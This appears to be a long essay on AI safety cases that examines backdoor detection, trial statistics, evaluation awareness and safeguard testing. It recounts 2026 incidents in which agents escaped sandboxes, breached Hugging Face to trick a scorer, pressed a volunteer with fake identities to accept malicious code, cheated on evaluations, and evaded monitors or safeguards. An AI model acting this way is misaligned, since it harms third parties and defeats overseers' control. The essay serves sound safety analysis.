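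The proof covers a bank that can only submit inputs and read the results. A bank that could inspect the weights might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a second backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with the weights and training data, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. They prove this only for two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer, and not for large language models.

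Defenders have better prospects against attackers who can only add examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if such an attacker can teach a model to recognise a trigger from m labelled examples, a defender with m labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked for the attacker. When the rule was too complex for the defender to learn, the model could not learn it either.

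The defender in Kaneko's result needs examples of the trigger, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor wouldn't have any. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training, as in the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues.

An honest developer has no reason to plant a backdoor in its own model, but a company that downloads someone else's weights can't be sure that the trainer didn't plant one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, using randomness it did not choose. This proof would be evidence about how the model was made, which no number of test prompts can replace.

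### What clean trials show

Suppose that nobody has planted anything, and testers give the model n tasks without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The rate could also be zero, but the trials do not show that. The developer would need about 300 million clean trials to lower the upper bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses.

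The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that their tasks come from the same mix as the tasks in deployment. Ten thousand small variations on 100 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. A thousand customer service conversations without a failure do not bound the failure rate of an agent with access to a company's servers.

Developers can learn more from each prompt if they measure how close the model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a bad output, even when the model nearly always refuses. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to make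 a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

In the invented example below, developers have estimated the first two rows from 1,000 test prompts. Since −ln p falls by a quarter with the first tenfold increase in prompts, they assume that it will fall by a quarter with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Probability that the worst prompt produces a bad output |
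|---|---|---|
| 100 (estimated) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (estimated) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the settings they tried, the method's forecasts for the worst prompt were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

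They also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from the company that deploys a model). The average forecast error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when none of the test prompts had made the model favour the bad action, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

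*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to estimate the chance of meeting at least one very risky query. If a share s of queries exceeds some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n queries does is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in a million, the chance over a million queries is about 63%.

Both methods extrapolate to more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set and did not study changes in the type of query. They acknowledge that real adversaries adapt and that users find new uses for models. The method therefore suits a company that can sample its own traffic and update the forecast as it goes. Because nobody can sample deployments that do not exist yet, the method cannot support a claim about every deployment.

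### Tests that a model recognises

Tests also become less informative when a model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental training run that aimed only to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

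OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a test in which o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging and was told that an honest grade would prevent its release. The model sometimes graded honestly only because it had worked out that it was being tested. To find out how common this effect was, the researchers edited the model's reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added them.

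Training OpenAI's o3 against covert actions reduced their rate from 13% to 0.4%, but also raised the share of samples that mentioned a test from 2.3% to 4.5%. On conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the figures are not directly comparable. It does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but evaluation awareness is one possible reason.

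A simple calculation shows how misleading the effect could be. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises:

failure rate in tests = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it does not think it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 4%, which is close enough to 5% to be useful. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the rate a developer should expect in a deployment that the model does not mistake for a test.

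Developers can only partly measure a. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that its figures for reasoning about grading and monitoring cover only what the model writes in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. A model might recognise a test without writing that it has. Because these measurements depend on the written reasoning, it is valuable to keep that reasoning readable. Feakins and colleagues recommend that, before building a new architecture, managers consider whether better performance justifies making the reasoning harder to read.

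Apollo Research also reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used for released models makes them more inclined to seek reward. Testers are seeing less misbehaviour, which could be because models are better aligned or because they are better at doing what they think the grader wants. Both explanations predict the same test scores, but they predict different behaviour where there is no grader.

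### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a serious failure in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models had to break into a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

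In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a volunteer to approve the code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Other agents later found and reused accounts that one agent had left behind.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on the work of others. The other five models had no recorded cases in 44 runs. If those runs were divided about equally, each model had roughly nine, and nine runs without a recorded case are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 30%.

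AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to download tools. An error in some prompts led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without this error. The prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several that they were not, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, so it had in effect assumed that good behaviour would carry over to a new setting.

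AISI stresses that the public does not get these models in this configuration. It cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and it does not know when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. These caveats matter for the companies' own deployments, but they would not be enough to defend a safety claim about a model's weights, because anyone running an open-weight model can connect it to the internet without a classifier and write careless instructions.

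Milder failures were common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested for cheating on its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, by taking prohibited or out-of-scope actions. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not admit it when questioned afterwards.

Two tests of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, gave opposite results. OpenAI built one test after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, to check whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. AISI ran the other test in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It measured how often a pre-release version of Astra, without being asked, attacked out-of-scope targets through their software suppliers. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain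 attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exceeded the permitted scope, without production safeguards | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much better aligned than Sol in one test and much worse in the other. This may be partly because AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as the inclination to attack, and Astra is the more capable model. Even so, a developer who had seen only the 0% result would have badly underestimated how often Astra exceeds its scope in AISI's setting.

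*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports a broader simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard. Astra received about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, a rate that would produce more than 60,000 flags in 100 million similar tasks.

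Good results for one version of a model may not carry over to the next. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

### Evidence for a general disposition

Alignment training may still teach more than isolated habits. Developers use character training to try to give a model broad dispositions, such as honesty, which they hope it will apply in situations nobody anticipated. The anti-scheming experiments offer some support for this hope. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of situations to consult written principles before acting. Covert actions then became about 30 times rarer across 26 evaluations that other researchers had independently built to differ from the training.

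The researchers also trained a copy of o4-mini to pursue a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed even that sabotage, although further testing still found cases of it. Emergent misalignment is also weak evidence that training can produce broad dispositions, because if narrow training can make a model behave worse in many situations, the right training might make it behave better in many. But bad behaviour spreads unevenly, and good behaviour may too.

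Audits could add a different kind of evidence, although the examiners in the auditing game for sandbagging misclassified most of the models. Apollo Research wants third parties to evaluate models during training as well. An auditor who saw earlier versions of a model could compare its behaviour before and after it began to recognise tests.

OpenAI concedes that Astra's results show a need for audits that look beyond the chain of thought. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, is the most direct way to do this. Anthropic has sketched a safety case in which researchers identify patterns of activity linked to concepts such as deception and truth. They then change the activity linked to truth so that the model treats a statement such as "this is a real, unmonitored deployment" as true. If the model's behaviour stays the same, that is evidence that its good behaviour does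 not depend on expecting a test.

The researchers would test the method on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether the patterns appeared each time and whether switching them off stopped the misbehaviour. They would never use the patterns in training, because the model could then learn to hide them. The sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic says none of its sketches fully succeeds.

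If the method worked, it would support a more general claim than trials without misbehaviour can, because it looks for a cause of misbehaviour that might be common to many settings. But the sketch also includes monitoring during deployment. The developer would end a session when the most worrying patterns appeared, and replace the model with a weaker one if this happened more than a few times. The developer could not take these steps for a copy running on a stranger's computer.

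### Alignment within one deployment

In their debate-based sketch, Buhl and colleagues limit their alignment claim to an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy of the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Another copy answers staff questions but cannot run code. The danger is that the agent sabotages research, for example by reporting false results that staff cannot easily check.

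The company trains the agent to be honest by having two AI systems debate the answer to a question and rewarding them according to a human judge's decision. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each. This should prevent a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

The safety argument then has four steps. First, training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies. Second, debaters who play those strategies give wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases. Third, continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε. Fourth, the deployment can tolerate an error rate of ε.

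The argument depends on the stakes being low. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, and k the number of decisions before retraining can correct a problem. Buhl and colleagues require ρ × k to be small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could cost at most $1,000 and the company retrained the agent after every 100 decisions, a new fault could cost about $100,000 before retraining corrected it. An agent that could release a pathogen would not meet this condition, because a single error could be catastrophic.

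This approach avoids much of the difficulty with rare failures, because the developer only has to show that they are rare enough for this deployment. But Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Among other things, developers lack evidence that the model is not exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a model acting as a debater might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting exploration hacking but no reliable method.

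Even a complete version of the argument would apply only while the company keeps control of the agent. A thief who copied the weights would have no reason to continue the debate training, so k would have no limit. The thief could also connect the agent to the internet, which would raise ρ.

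## How does an argument about one deployment work?

The developer of the hypothetical model M can offer it through an API if safeguards keep the risk of that deployment acceptable, even though the developer cannot argue that M lacks dangerous cyber skills or show that it will behave well in every setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for a safety case based on specific measures against misuse once a model has a dangerous skill.

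*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of this kind for an imaginary AI assistant, offered through an API, that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer claims that, with the safeguards, the expected harm from the assistant stays below a set limit.

### The premises

The developer starts by stating who can use the model and which of those people could be dangerous. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer checks customers' identities, so a banned user cannot easily open another account. They consider only novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer must therefore use experts' reading of the capability tests to argue that the assistant adds no serious risk except by helping novices. That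 claim would be hard to defend in cyber, where Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers.

The developer then decides which requests and tools to allow. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Allowed and forbidden requests can be similar. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, any user can have Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs because people who work without the source code are more likely to be attackers.

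The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests. One classifier checks each request before the assistant receives it, and another checks the request and the answer together. Every 24 hours, the developer updates the assistant and the classifiers with newly discovered jailbreaks.

The developer logs every request that its classifiers block so that it can detect misuse. It suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities. The logs don't include attacks that the classifiers miss, so the developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

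The developer also commits to a response time. In the example, once it learns that the risk is approaching the limit, it has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Toh and Jain note that a company hosting a model can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model.

Finally, the developer has to say which changes would invalidate the argument. A new tool, a wider group of users, looser identity checks or a retrained model could each require a new argument. Theft of the weights could too, but Clymer and colleagues assume that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards.

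### From premises to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues combine these premises in an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it. Suppose that attackers make N attempts a year and that a successful attempt does harm H on average. Let p(t) be the probability that an attacker who spends t days on an attempt succeeds, and let f(t) describe how long attackers persist. The expected harm per year is:

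R = N × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average probability of success across all attempts. R₀ is the expected harm without the assistant, R₁ is the expected harm with an assistant without safeguards, and R₂ is the expected harm with an assistant with safeguards. The assistant with safeguards adds R₂ − R₀ to the expected harm.

The safeguards reduce the risk by costing attackers time. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then:

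p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

The attacker needs more days of work to have the same chance of success as before, and many attackers will give up before then.

In an invented example for M, 40 unskilled attackers attempt a serious cyberattack each year, and each successful attack does $500 million of damage. Thirty of the attackers give up after 30 days and the other ten after 90 days. The limit on added harm is $20 million a year. Tests show that attackers would spend two out of every three days getting past the safeguards. They would therefore get as much done in 90 days with the safeguarded M as in 30 days with an unprotected M. Those who give up after 30 days would get only as much done as in ten days with an unprotected M, which is no better than working without M.

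| Situation | Success rate of the 30 who stop after 30 days | Success rate of the 10 who stop after 90 days | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No M | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.04 | $20 million |
| M without safeguards | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.4 | $200 million |
| M with safeguards | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.065 | $32.5 million |

With safeguards, M adds $12.5 million of expected harm a year, which is below the limit. Without them, it adds $180 million.

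The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If there were 80 attackers instead of 40, the added harm would double to $25 million. If getting past the safeguards took only half of the attackers' time, they would make as much progress as in 15 and 45 days with an unprotected M. If the success rates at those points were 0.1% and 1%, the added harm would be $45 million.

Testers can measure how much time the safeguards add to an attack, but the developer has to ask experts to estimate the number of attempts, the harm and the attackers' persistence. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose cautious values, but if they are too cautious, the uplift model will keep giving false alarms.

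The response time also affects the result. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a field, and M's safeguards fail completely. If attackers benefited at once, a month without safeguards would bring the added harm for the year to about $26 million, which is over the limit. A week without them would bring it to just under $16 million.

Attackers need time to use the extra help. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a response within one month was fast enough. A one-month response would be too slow for an attack that took only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. The method is also hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

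### Testing the safeguards

The developer estimates E(r) by paying red-teamers to get harmful requests answered. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with proven skill at this, pay them large sums for success and exclude anyone with shares in the company. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered over time, and compares the answers with those of the unprotected model. It adds a time penalty for each ban a red-teamer would have received, because actual bans would interrupt the search. A separate team measures how long a banned user would need to regain access.

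*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several classifier systems at Anthropic. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

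| Classifier system | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first check, costlier second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The newer systems had about half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. Even if the single classifier were no better than the previous generation, testers would have had about a one in four chance of finding so few vulnerabilities in it. The time testers needed is further evidence of improvement. They found four attacks that got the previous generation to answer all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each, and one that did so with the single classifier, which took 100 hours.

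The final system adds a detector that monitors the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers. That is a good result, but participants in the paid testing programme had also found no such attack on the two-stage system in the last row of the table. Experts outside the programme later found such attacks on that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

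A deployed system also faces many more attackers than a test does. By the rule for clean trials, 1,700 hours of testing without a successful attack are consistent with one success about every 570 hours. At that rate, 1,000 people who each spent ten hours attacking the system could find as many as 18 successful attacks on average. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after launch.

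An attacker who gets past the classifiers may end up with a less capable assistant. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. They worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

Refusal training alone gives less protection. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would still have about an even chance of succeeding against Astra at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter test, which a model passes only if it resists all of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. OpenAI runs these tests without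 the classifiers that also protect the public version.

### One set of weights, two arguments

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted people and organisations. It relaxes some biology safeguards for these users and plans to do the same in cybersecurity.

An inability argument about Mythos's weights would not hold for cyber. With safeguards off, Mythos wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had since fixed, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

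Anthropic argues that Fable's users cannot access this skill. A detector screens all traffic and sends anything related to cyber to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. If a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The classifiers consistently blocked Fable in Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable adds no cyber capability beyond what Opus 4.8 already offers. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers work, because the model behind them is as capable as Mythos.

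Outside testers found few weaknesses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Its testers got an exploit in four sessions, but a weaker second model had supplied the critical parts. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 200 questions, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

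Anthropic has found no jailbreak of critical severity, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to use and effective on many dangerous tasks. It describes jailbreaking Fable's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. That caution is justified, because 74 hours without a universal jailbreak are consistent with an average rate of one every 25 hours.

The argument for Mythos depends more on who has access. In the uplift model, vetting reduces the number of attempts, N, but does little to reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. This kind of argument therefore needs evidence about the customers, such as who they are and how they protect their accounts, and tests of the model cannot provide it.

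Some evidence can support both arguments. When Anthropic released the previous pair in June, Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they were the same underlying model. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the instructions in a deployment also affect behaviour. Without a system prompt, the 5.1 model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own chat site, the figure was 99.53%. The failure rate therefore fell from about 5.3% to 0.5% with the same weights. (The graders were strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much detail.)

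In biology, Anthropic combines the two kinds of argument. It judges that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so it relies on safeguards against that. For new weapons, it makes an inability argument. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop one.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in cyber, the level above High. In one internal test, it took 41 hours in total to find unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and build a working attack on the official release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. At launch, the public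 version could help with defensive work such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

OpenAI's argument also has to cover harm that Astra might do without a malicious user. The company therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and automatically stops activity that appears unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. The argument therefore depends partly on Astra not trying to evade the monitors.

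### What the approach permits and what it costs

If every release required a safety claim about the model's weights, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to withhold these models or make them much weaker at cybersecurity tasks. With arguments about specific deployments, they could offer the models' ordinary skills to the public and plan to give selected defenders access to the more dangerous ones. They can also adjust the safeguards after release. For example, Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did.

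A company has to keep paying for the safeguards as long as the deployment lasts. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for jailbreaks. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. A company also needs people to vet customers, investigate accounts and keep testing the safeguards. Preparing the safeguards can also delay a release. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger training runs for longer.

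Safeguards also use computation. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's tool use takes a significant amount. Classifiers now need much less than they once did. Anthropic's original system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested would add about 1%, if the savings they measured apply to the original 23%.

The classifiers also refuse some requests from honest users. The original classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, and the final system still flagged 0.05%, or 500 requests in every million. If ten of the million were malicious, at least 490 of the 500 flagged requests would come from honest users.

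The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5 does, and Anthropic attributes this to a deliberately wide safety margin. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users can sometimes review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

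Developers also have to repeat some of the analysis whenever a deployment changes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to limit the model's help with building frontier AI without telling the user. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction and began visibly switching such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic then had to revise its system card, including a note about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard.

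By the end of September, OpenAI had also extended Astra's system card to cover two more models and "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent may take many more actions between human checks than a chatbot does, so safety tests of the chatbot would not be enough for the agent.

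## What happens when a deployment's conditions fail?

If one premise of a safety argument about a deployment turns out to be false, the argument no longer supports any conclusion about the risk. This happened repeatedly in 2026, mostly in tests where developers had switched off safeguards because they thought the environment was sealed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability. It relied instead on running each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents.

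In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI explains why neither condition held. OpenAI gave the agents access to a shared internal service that supplied the software packages they needed. The agents used it to leave messages for one another, then found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. Some inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to their tasks. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into its systems, gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories.

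Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. METR's figures are approximate because its data left out a small fraction of the activity and it had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

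OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

| Date | Sign of failure | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects unusual scanning of the internal network | Staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have administrator control of the package service | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it with some flaws fixed, and resumes cyber tests on July 7 |
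| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident affects its data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stop the tests and find the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. It eventually blocked ExploitGym completely, removed the package service from that research environment, and by July 25 had stopped all training and use of the research model.

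### The misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had relied on a supposedly sealed environment built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, and had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

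The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it began its review in late July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that in August Anthropic discovered a fourth case, which had happened in January. A scan of about 481 million transcripts identified the same four incidents and, according to Anthropic, no others as serious.

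Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

Other developers had similar failures. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular also ran the environments in an incident Meta disclosed and in a separate one involving OpenAI models. An Irregular spokesperson said the same problem caused Meta's incident and Anthropic's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some environments had unintended internet access and states that the company has fixed this. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that a misconfigured sandbox gave a Google Gemini model internet access in May, and that the model entered three companies' systems.

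### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was a public product with its safeguards switched on when it was suspended in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the suspension to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. After learning of the report, the US government applied export controls on June 12, three days after the release, that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

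Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and users regained access on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

The premise that the safeguards would block such requests was false for this one technique, but Anthropic's conclusion about the risk may still have been true. When Anthropic tested weaker models, many found the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration, so the bypass may have given attackers nothing new. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic also reports that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

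How long and how widely the model was suspended depended on the premise that Anthropic could legally serve its customers without knowing their nationality, which had little to do with the classifiers. But Anthropic could at least comply, because it held the weights. If it had published them, neither Anthropic nor the government could have withdrawn the model.

### Internal testing as a deployment

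Buhl and colleagues' definition of deployment excludes capability tests. Agents running on OpenAI's research model harmed another company, but a safety case written for a release would not have covered that model because OpenAI was never going to release it.

A safety argument for a product does not carry over to a test of the same weights. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with OpenAI's production instructions and software. A developer who measured only the product would greatly underestimate the danger of the test. Anthropic likewise writes that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

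A developer does not need an elaborate safety argument for each test of a weak model. In 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack without hints, so a developer could reasonably rely on its inability to break out of a sandbox. With a stronger model, the developer runs the test to find out what the model can do, but needs to know that beforehand to contain it safely. One approach is to start from the previous model's results, assume the new model is considerably more capable, and begin in an environment with no network connection. The developer can then add tools in stages.

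This caution makes the tests less informative, because a model without a browser or realistic targets may score below its true ability. Anthropic wants the field to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. The same question arises during training, and OpenAI later made a proposal on safety cases for that stage.

### Layers that fail together

Developers often rely on several layers of safeguards, any of which could stop an attack. For two layers, A and B:

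P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

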